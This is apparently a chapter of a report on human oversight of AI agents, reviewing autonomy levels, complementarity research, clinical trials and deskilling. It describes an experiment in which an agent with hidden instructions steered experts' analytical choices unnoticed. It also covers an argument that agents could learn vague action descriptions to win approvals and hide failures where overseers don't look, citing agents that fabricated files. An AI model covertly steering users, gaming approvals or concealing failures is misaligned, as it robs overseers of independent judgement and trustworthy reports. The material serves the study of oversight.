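LookOut could help with one small job, but agents can now carry out long tasks by themselves, so their designers have to decide how much to leave to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles a user can have. It illustrates all five with the same agent and the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

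| User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time. |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over. |
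| Approver | The agent works alone and turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent. |
| Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its activity log and shut it down. |

The collaborator's role is the clearest case of co-working. An approver decides whether a few actions go ahead and is at most on the loop for the rest. An observer is on the loop and can intervene only with an emergency switch.

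Feng and colleagues treat the user's role as a design choice separate from the agent's capabilities, so even a very capable agent can consult its user at every stage. They also warn against reading too much into the difference between the approver and observer roles, because an agent that needs only one simple approval to do something harmful may be about as risky as one that needs none. They leave open how to stop approvers from rubber-stamping and how to detect an agent that exploits a user's inattention to get risky actions approved.

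*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five roles to rate agents that organisations build for their own use. It calls for stricter governance as an agent's autonomy grows.

### Planning a spreadsheet with an agent

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft tested a planning mode for Excel, which the company has since released in Excel Copilot. If a user requests a household budget, for example, the agent asks about the period it should cover and the sources of income, then proposes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. The user can reorder, rewrite or delete steps, or ask for changes in the chat. The agent can read the workbook but can't edit it until the user presses a button to carry out the plan. The user can also run only the first few steps and look at the result before continuing.

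Twenty-four people each did one task with the planning mode and a similar one without it. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a budget or choosing a holiday from a table of destinations. In planning mode, participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions and stated only 14% of their requirements after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 41% without planning. The questions therefore led people to state more of what they wanted before the agent acted.

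Participants paid less attention to the plan itself. Only ten of the 24 changed the first version, and only two edited it directly, although 14 praised being able to edit it directly. Participants took longer with planning than without it (10.4 minutes against 8.8). They preferred planning on nearly every measure of creativity and collaboration, but the finished spreadsheets were much the same.

The other 14 may have read the plan and been happy with it, since a personal budget has no single right answer. The share who changed it, 42%, is close to the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject. But the plans contained no planted faults, so the study can't show whether people would have found one.

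Once the user and the agent agree on a plan, the agent makes most of the remaining decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used AI classifiers to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The options an agent offers may also influence people's own choices. An instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about twelve. Experts also had more successful sessions, so letting the agent do more per instruction may have been sensible, but it meant that the people best able to recognise a bad step were leaving more steps between checks.

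### When a team beats its better member

Complementarity means that a human and an AI do better together than either does alone. A team that only outperforms the human may not meet this standard, because the AI might have done better still by itself.

Take a task with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and the person in 75%, and their errors are independent. Multiplying the rates gives four groups of cases:

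| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Person wrong | 22.5% | 2.5% |

The person and the AI give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong. If the team keeps the answers they agree on, it only has to choose between them when they disagree. Only the person is right in 7.5% of cases, and only the AI is right in 22.5%.

Let *r* be the share of the 7.5% in which the person overrides the AI, and *w* the share of the 22.5% in which they do so. Each override in the first group corrects an error, and each one in the second creates an error. The team's accuracy is therefore:

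90% + 7.5% × *r* − 22.5% × *w*

This is higher than 90% only if 7.5*r* is greater than 22.5*w*, so *r* must be more than three times *w*. Overriding therefore helps only if the person is more than three times as likely to override when they are right as when they are wrong.

When errors are independent, the required ratio is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. Here the AI's odds are 9 to 1 and the person's are 3 to 1, so the ratio is 3. If the AI's accuracy improves to 97%, its odds rise to about 32 to 1. Only the person is then right in 2.25% of cases and only the AI in 24.25%, so the ratio rises to about 11.

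A reviewer might override the AI in 60% of the disagreements where the reviewer is right and 10% of those where the reviewer is wrong. With the 90% AI, this reviewer raises the team's accuracy from 90% to about 92%. With the 97% AI, the same override rates lower accuracy from 97% to about 96%, because there are far fewer errors to correct and slightly more right answers to spoil.

Assuming independent errors is also generous, since a blurred scan may mislead both the doctor and the AI. The share of cases where only the AI is right always exceeds the share where only the person is right by the gap in their accuracy, which is 15 points with the 90% AI. If shared difficulties cut the person's share from 7.5% to 3%, the AI's share falls from 22.5% to 18%, and the required ratio doubles from three to six.

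An AI's stated confidence can help a person working with it do better than either would alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better it separated them, the more likely people using the AI were to outperform both the AI alone and themselves without it.

The yes-or-no condition doesn't cover questions with more than two possible answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that on these questions, a team may arrive at an answer that neither the person nor the AI first proposed. If a doctor and an AI start with different diagnoses, for example, they could settle on a third.

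### Clinicians who kept their own answers

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general form of this condition that doesn't require independent errors. If the AI is more accurate than the person and the team keeps the answers the two agree on, the team is more accurate than either alone exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

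They then examined seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and gave a final answer. In three sets, the teams were more accurate than either member alone, and the clinicians alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, so the condition was not met, and the teams did worse than the AI alone.

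Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts point instead to clinicians rejecting correct advice. Across the four failed sets, clinicians whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice in 1,019 of 1,188 cases (86%), but those whose first answer was wrong also kept it against right advice in 1,339 of 2,016 cases (66%).

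The clinicians were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to override the AI when they were right as when they were wrong, and the team needed a ratio of 1.7 to beat the AI. Telling them to trust the AI less would have been the wrong advice. All four sets used a simulated AI, though, and people who commit to an answer first may defend it more strongly than people who see the advice first.

### A trial of clinicians and a custom chatbot

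Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a system built to compare a clinician's and an AI's separate answers. They wanted to know why the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial had gained so little from a chatbot that outscored them. They turned GPT-4 into a diagnostic partner using only written instructions, without retraining it. It analysed the case, then set its diagnoses beside the clinician's, marking who had proposed each one and where the two agreed. It also gave a short critique of the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The clinician could then question or dispute any of this.

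The 70 participants were American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources, such as medical reference sites, then gave their answers to the AI and decided whether to revise them. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

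| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both ways of working with the AI led to higher scores than conventional resources. The 3-point difference between them was not statistically significant, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly.

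The AI's own score is given as 90% in the abstract. That appears to be the median, which is 89.5% in the discussion, while the 87% in the results is the average. The clinicians' scores are also averages, so they should be compared with the 87%. Neither group beat the AI's average, and the trial found no complementarity. The trial also doesn't show that the teams were as good as the AI, because the AI's score comes from only 30 answers and the trial could have missed a real difference.

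The 75% is the score of the 43 AI-second clinicians on their own first answers, so some of their rise to 82% could come from taking a second look at the case. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have shown how much. The AI-first clinicians answered only once, so a second look can't explain their 85%.

In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12, or 8%. Eleven of those 12 scores fell by one point out of four. A hospital would also want to know how much harm the worse answers could do, and Everett and colleagues call for that kind of assessment before anyone decides to use such a system.

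The AI's answers also shifted towards the clinicians'. In the AI-second group, the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering what the clinician had written. Everett and colleagues checked this in 58 cases, half from each group. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's own analysis in 48% of cases where it had received them, compared with 3% where it had not. The proposed next steps matched completely in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

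This undermines the point of comparing two answers. If a clinician starts with a wrong diagnosis and the AI repeats it, the display shows what look like two separate opinions in agreement, when there is really only one. Asking clinicians to answer first may keep the AI from influencing their judgement, but their answer could still influence the AI's analysis. The simplest solution is for software to run the model on the case alone, save its answer, and only then show it the clinician's. Everett and colleagues relied instead on an instruction, which the model didn't reliably follow. The model also failed to produce the side-by-side comparison in 10% of AI-second cases.

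Clinicians made limited use of the chance to argue with the AI. Fourteen of the 43 in the AI-second group took its advice without discussing it. They wrote nothing to it beyond the required case and answers, yet all 14 changed something after reading its analysis.

Everett and colleagues credit their custom design for the improvement over Goh and colleagues' result. The two trials used the same cases and scoring scheme, and the AI alone did about equally well in both, with medians of 89.5% and 92%. But no group in the newer trial used an ordinary chatbot, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the design. Its participants also had more practice with generative AI, with 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial.

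The two results are also compatible, since a true benefit of about 6 percentage points would fit both trials. Goh and colleagues found a gain of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), and Everett and colleagues found a gain of 6.8 points in their AI-second group (interval 4.0 to 9.6). *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that Goh and colleagues' result rules out a large benefit from the ordinary chatbot but not a modest one. The review adds that Goh and colleagues never tested their explanations for the physicians' poor use of the model, such as bad prompting or dismissing correct suggestions.

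### What hundreds of experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments to see how often teams achieve complementarity. On average, teams did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' *g*). Teams had performance losses on tasks that involved making decisions and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content.

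Team performance also depended on whether the human or the AI was stronger to begin with. According to the summary of results in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams outperformed their better member by 0.46 when the human was stronger and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The clinical data from Campagner and colleagues follow the same pattern.

Most of the systems in those experiments were older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. AI agents find the papers, extract the results and update the totals as new studies appear. Teams beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the human and the AI by 0.35. The shortfall remains with newer AI, but it isn't clear whether the gap has grown, because the uncertainty ranges for 0.35 and the earlier 0.23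 overlap.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether the AI would have done as well without them. A company that only compares staff using an AI assistant with unaided staff won't find this out either.

The new analysis also suggests that the earlier difference between kinds of task may arise because people have more to add when the AI isn't already far ahead. The AI alone outperformed humans by a wide margin on decisions, while the two were more evenly matched at creating content.

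Teams also did better in experiments where the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is weak evidence for dividing the work rather than having both answer the same question, because those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues present the finding as a hypothesis for controlled tests. They also checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

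Some teams do achieve complementarity. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with help from a language model and a conventional ordering algorithm. People using both scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, people using only the algorithm and the language model using the algorithm.

### Better scores and fewer corrections

Complementarity concerns the quality of the team's answers. An overseer has the narrower job of catching the AI's errors, and a team's answers can improve while its human members get worse at catching those errors.

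Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Many of them were typical of AI oversight, such as whether an agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. When three people judged an item without help, their most common answer was right 62.5% of the time.

In one form of help, Google's Gemini model split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit these and complete the rest. Committee accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on items that Gemini alone got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The published percentages work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 items:

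| | Committee right without help | Committee right with help |
|---|---|---|
| 634 items Gemini got right | 493 | 565 |
| 366 items Gemini got wrong | 132 | 80 |
| All 1,000 items | 625 | 645 |

The committees gained 72 right answers on items where Gemini was right and lost 52 on items where it was wrong. The help therefore produced a small net gain of 20 right answers, but the committees corrected about 40% fewer of Gemini's errors, which is a serious loss if correcting Gemini is their job.

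On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so participants mostly reviewed its answers. In another form of help, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of items and 16% on another. Committees recognised 89.7% of unsafe agent plans unaided, 84.9% with Gemini's help and 81.2% with Sonnet's.

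Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. They also sorted the items by the answers each model gave alone, which may have differed from what participants saw. But the loss of corrections appeared with both forms of help and was much larger than the changes in overall accuracy.

On 13.2% of all items, the unaided committee was right and Gemini was wrong. Someone who always knew whose answer to use could have reached 76.6% accuracy, compared with about 63% for either alone. Shi and colleagues tried to make that choice automatically, mostly by comparing the person's confidence with the model's. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and pairings, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the more accurate of the two alone.

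*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports more success at Google DeepMind with a narrower task, checking facts in AI output. Using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with people's gave better results than either alone. People relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found and still had to reach their own verdict.

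## How working together weakens independent judgement and skill

In co-working, the AI has usually influenced the question, the options and the evidence long before anything is ready for review. The person may check every figure and still never consider an option the AI left out. Someone who works this way for months may also lose some of the skill needed to notice what is missing.

### An agent with a hidden preference

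In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested how far an agent can steer experts on questions with more than one reasonable answer. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to tell causes from coincidences. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't said how to measure productivity.

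Participants had to make four choices before they could produce an estimate. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare how farms changed over time | Compare farms' levels, adjusting for their differences |
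| Farms covered | Only those enrolled in the service | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. The fifth decision was whether to recommend expanding the service or stopping it.

A separate coin flip for each participant and decision determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, and to change its mind if the data clearly weighed against it. No participant suspected this.

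On the four analytical choices, participants took the agent's option 86% of the time. That option was picked by coin flip, so the rate would have been 50% if the agent had no influence. Participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

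Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The 15% figure is weaker evidence that participants were unaware of the agents' influence than it looks. Analysts asked to justify a method normally give the reasons for it, whoever thought of them. These participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a manager reading the justifications would rarely have learned that an agent had argued for the choice.

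A manager who searched the analyses for mistakes wouldn't have learned it either. Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias requires evidence that the advice was wrong. Both options were defensible, so following the agent didn't meet that definition. A review designed to catch errors will correctly pass such an analysis.

### How much the experiment proves

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller. When the agent favoured a recommendation, participants were 17 percentage points more likely to give it, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). With 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

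The earlier choices may have mattered more. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the agent's four preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% but yield per unit of cost by only 1%. An agent that persuades the analyst to use the second measure has nearly settled the recommendation without arguing for it.

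The trial used one task with invented data. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started. The trial also had no group in which a human colleague argued for one side, so it cannot show that people defer more to an agent than to a confident person who speaks first.

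The hidden instructions probably made the agent more insistent than usual, but ordinary agents have preferences too. KIberblick reports that, without the instructions, the agent made five two-way choices and picked the same one of the 32 possible combinations in 91% of runs. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found a related effect in unaltered agents that analysed data on medicine, elections and geopolitics. When the researchers changed only the description of what the numbers represented, the agents' analyses shifted toward the model's existing beliefs. Users seldom ask an agent about those beliefs, and the decision record rarely includes them.

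The agent also brought benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code and took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 55% and 90 minutes for those done without. But the comparison was not randomised. Only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光* (2026). The percentages correspond to about three flawed analyses out of 50 with AI and six out of 11 without. Still, the difference is large, and an employer that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence might get worse analysis.

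Following the agent did no demonstrable harm in this trial, because neither option was worse. Following an AI adviser did cause harm in an experiment that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published in September 2026. The 233 participants rated options before and after consulting an adviser, on decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful. A company that relies on user satisfaction to detect bad advice from its assistant may therefore get little warning.

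### Formal and real authority

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. The organisation scholar Nicolai Foss questions that assumption in a November 2026 essay on the trial. He uses a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole introduced in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

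Formal and real authority separate when one party knows much more than the other. A director may have the right to overrule a department head, but a director who knows little about the department and trusts its head should usually accept the head's recommendation. The department head then has most of the real authority, although the director keeps the formal authority. The analysts in Anthropic's trial were in the director's position, except that they were experts in the methods and could have investigated the alternatives themselves.

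The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the example of a recruiter who reviews a shortlist drawn up by AI. The recruiter can reject anyone on it, but the best candidate may be someone the system ranked 40th, whom the recruiter will never see. Reviewing the shortlist more carefully would not reveal that this person was left out.

People can also check the wrong thing. In *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, Heil (2026) recalls a workshop where users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant checked that the sources behind an answer existed, but not whether they were current; none had been updated that year. The users verified the sources the assistant had chosen, when they should have asked whether better ones were available.

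According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), a UK parliamentary committee argued in September 2026 that anyone reviewing an automated decision should be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. A time log or signature can't show whether a reviewer meets that standard.

### Several approvals and one source

When organisations doubt a judgement, they often collect more opinions. This works if the opinions are independent, but they may not be when everyone consults the same model.

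Suppose three analysts at a company separately make one of the choices in the farming study, all using the same agent. If each follows the agent's default 86% of the time, all three will choose that default in about 64% of cases (0.86³), compared with 12.5% if each tossed a coin. The 86% comes from an agent instructed to argue its side, so the real figure may be lower. But a manager who sees three matching reports is likely to read them as confirmation, when all three may reflect the same model's preference. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of such false consensus, including in safety reviews of AI itself.

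Approvals given one after another have a similar weakness. Suppose three managers read the same AI-written briefing, and in 40% of flawed proposals the briefing omits the fact that would expose the flaw. In the other 60%, each manager independently has a 50% chance of noticing the flaw. One manager then catches 30% of the flawed proposals, and three catch 52.5%. If each manager used different evidence and caught 30% independently, the three would catch about 66%. With the shared briefing, adding managers can't raise the total above 60%, because none of them can see what the briefing omits. Giving one of the three the original documents would help more than adding a fourth manager.

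### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Independent judgement also depends on being able to do the task. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over. The best-known medical evidence of deskilling with modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. A standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

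*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on live video. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the AI, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced.

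| | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

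This is the skill an overseer needs. To catch a growth that the software misses, a doctor has to find it without a prompt.

However, the study compares two periods, and the AI was not the only thing that changed between them. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later three months, 74% more than before, so the doctors may have been more hurried or more tired. The later period also included a winter wave of Covid, which may have changed who came for an examination. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier (third row of the table). Their skills might have declined by more than the software could make up for, but both later rates would also be lower if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time for each patient.

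Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may have kept the skill but changed their habits, for instance by searching less thoroughly because they had grown used to a prompt. The effect on the patient is the same either way, but the distinction matters to a hospital because old habits may return within a week of turning the software off, while a lost skill needs retraining.

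Researchers could settle much of this with a trial that assigns doctors, instead of patients, to work with or without AI for six months. They would then test all the doctors unaided on the same recorded examinations, and again a few weeks later to see who recovers. Until then, the Polish study is a good reason for hospitals to monitor unaided performance, but only moderate evidence that AI caused the fall.

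### Skills people never acquire

People who start a task with AI may never learn to do it alone. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz about the concepts they had just used, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand.

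Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, but it concerns learning over a short session, not the decline of an established skill. Experienced doctors whose skills have declined can be reminded what a careful search involves, but an engineer who never understood the library has no earlier standard to return to. A company could train a generation of reviewers who have only seen the work done by the system they are meant to check.

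Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that many of the company's staff worried about losing deeper skills such as writing and critiquing code. These worries don't establish whether their skills declined, and people who had lost the ability to critique code might be poor judges of whether they had lost it.

### How overseeing agents could wear people down

Mitchell and colleagues combine these problems into a general argument that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its user takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests. The user also does less of the work and, like Bainbridge's industrial operators, loses practice, which makes it harder to tell when a shortcut has failed.

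Mitchell and colleagues add that developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their output, and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. If tired users approve almost anything, their approvals will look like evidence of good work.

An agent that needs approval to delete 30 old branches from a company's server could describe the action as "delete 30 shared branches, some of which belong to other people" or as "clean up old branches". If users who read only the description approve the first version 70% of the time and the second 97%, training the agent to win approval will teach it to write the second. The wording would make no difference if every user read the underlying command. The incentive to be vague therefore grows with the share of users who have stopped reading the command, and vaguer descriptions give the remaining users less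 reason to keep reading it.

The links in this argument have very different support.

| Link | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Routine oversight reduces attention | Research on vigilance; testers blocked fewer planted commands late in a session | Good evidence, though other causes may explain part of the testers' decline |
| Working with AI reduces skill | The colonoscopy study; the engineers' quiz scores | Some evidence, little of it from people who supervise agents |
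| Less skilled people miss more of the AI's errors | Inexperienced radiologists did worst when suggestions were wrong | Likely, but the evidence compares different people, not the same people over time |
| Developers train agents on users' approval | Training on human ratings is common | Well established for ratings, unclear for clicks at approval prompts |
| Careless approvals make later agents harder to oversee | Models can learn to flatter the people who rate them | Conjecture |

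Nobody has followed one group of overseers through the whole sequence, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the loop "potential". They also raise the possibility that an agent could learn what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and keep its failures there. They cite experiments in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files, but those experiments don't show that agents base the concealment on what a particular overseer is unlikely to inspect.

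The first three links would justify concern even without the last two, because an overseer can become worse at the job even if no developer trains on their approvals.

### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are temporary, since people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete and may learn the same about agents.

They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action partway through a running plan, which is much harder to keep track of. They also cite users' reports of difficulty paying attention and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. They argue that agents are changing too quickly for habits to catch up.

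The comparison with search engines is the strongest part of that reply. Reduced brain connectivity during essay writing doesn't show that someone reviews an agent's work badly, and self-reported boredom doesn't show how many errors people miss.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment that tests adaptation more directly, though only over a short time. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then cut its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. More than a third of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly, but an abrupt failure should have been easier to notice than a gradual one.

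People need feedback to adjust how much they trust an AI. A programmer whose agent breaks the build finds out within minutes and may trust it less next time. A radiologist may hear about a missed bleed days later, or never. An analyst who lets an agent choose between two defensible measures of productivity will get no correction, because neither choice is a mistake. People may well adapt when feedback is quick, but that gives little reason to expect them to adapt when it is late or absent.

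Expertise seems to help somewhat. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals doing a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but this meant they finished less. In the farming trial, however, years of experience gave no reliable protection. The difference may be that experts can recognise an invalid solution but have no error to detect when choosing between two valid ones. In either case, an organisation that relies on expertise for protection must consider where its future experts will come from.

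### Whether better tools will be enough

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the view that overseers mainly lack good explanations, readable logs and a clear record of the agent's reasoning, and some of the remedies they propose are tools. But they argue that an explanation still needs an attentive reader with enough skill to evaluate it, that people rarely engage with every detail, and that explanations can be wrong or can anchor the reader's judgement. They add that no display can make up for a ten-hour shift or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

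The farming trial supports them on explanations. Its agent gave honest, well-argued reasons for its choice, and participants adopted both. A clearer explanation of the same kind might have persuaded more of them. The researchers suggest that agents should present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first, but the trial tested neither.

Mitchell and colleagues don't fully answer a stronger version of the objection, which is that tools can take over a check instead of helping a person perform it. Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did, so for that task a better tool did more than improving the reviewers probably would have. This works where someone can specify in advance what a bad action looks like, but it doesn't help decide how a cooperative should define productivity.

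### Whether alignment will remove the need

The last objection is that agents will eventually act on their users' aims so reliably that nobody needs to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, while safety frameworks and laws require oversight now. They also doubt that an agent could be perfect for users whose needs conflict. If developers align agents by training them on people's preferences, the result depends on the same tired raters. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly replace human feedback with AI feedback, which leaves people even less able to correct the system.

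That last point also weakens their own feedback loop, because careless approvals do less damage in training if developers rely less on human approvals. The two concerns can both be valid for different companies, but they can't both apply fully to the same one.

The objection is reasonable when the task has a right answer, because routine human checking of a sufficiently reliable agent would probably introduce more errors than it corrected. But the agent in the farming trial was already honest and kept to the evidence, and it still made most of the choices that experts were supposed to make. An aligned agent could point out that a choice is open and ask what the board cares about, but somebody would have to know enough about farming, statistics and the board's aims to give a considered answer.

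## Conditions under which people do review

Reviewers need more than knowledge of the subject. A radiologist with thirty years' experience will still let a wrong report through if she can't correct it, can't see the scan, is too tired to concentrate or has a reason to sign quickly.

Each of these obstacles corresponds to one of the four conditions for effective oversight set out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). The table applies the conditions to a single case, in which the head-scan tool misses a small bleed at three in the morning and drafts a report with no findings.

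| Condition | Meaning | How the error gets through without it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can change the system or its effects | The radiologist corrects the report, but the emergency doctor's screen still shows the old version |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation and what to do about it | She sees the tool's report and probability score but not the scan |
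| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out | She has the scan open, but after eleven hours on shift her attention drifts past the bleed |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | She suspects a bleed but signs anyway, because her department ranks radiologists by reports per hour |

A remedy for one of these failures may not fix another. Training on how the tool fails would not help a radiologist whose corrections never arrive, since she already knows the report is wrong. Nor would a clearer display help a radiologist who loses her ranking if she studies it.

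Sterz and colleagues say the conditions come in degrees and leave open how much of each a given job requires. They also argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. A hospital that hides the scan from its radiologist therefore weakens its own case for blaming her. People seem to feel this themselves, since in *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one.

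Gaube and colleagues sort the causes of failure into human, technical and organisational factors, and break the knowledge condition into smaller steps. Information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. If the tool's confidence falls after a software update, for example, the hospital may not record the fall, may record it in a log that nobody opens, or may show a doctor a score of 61% that she takes as reassuring. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary that also lists time to assess the output as a separate condition.

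None of these frameworks predicts how many errors a person will catch. For that, the remedies have to go through trials.

### Answering before the AI does

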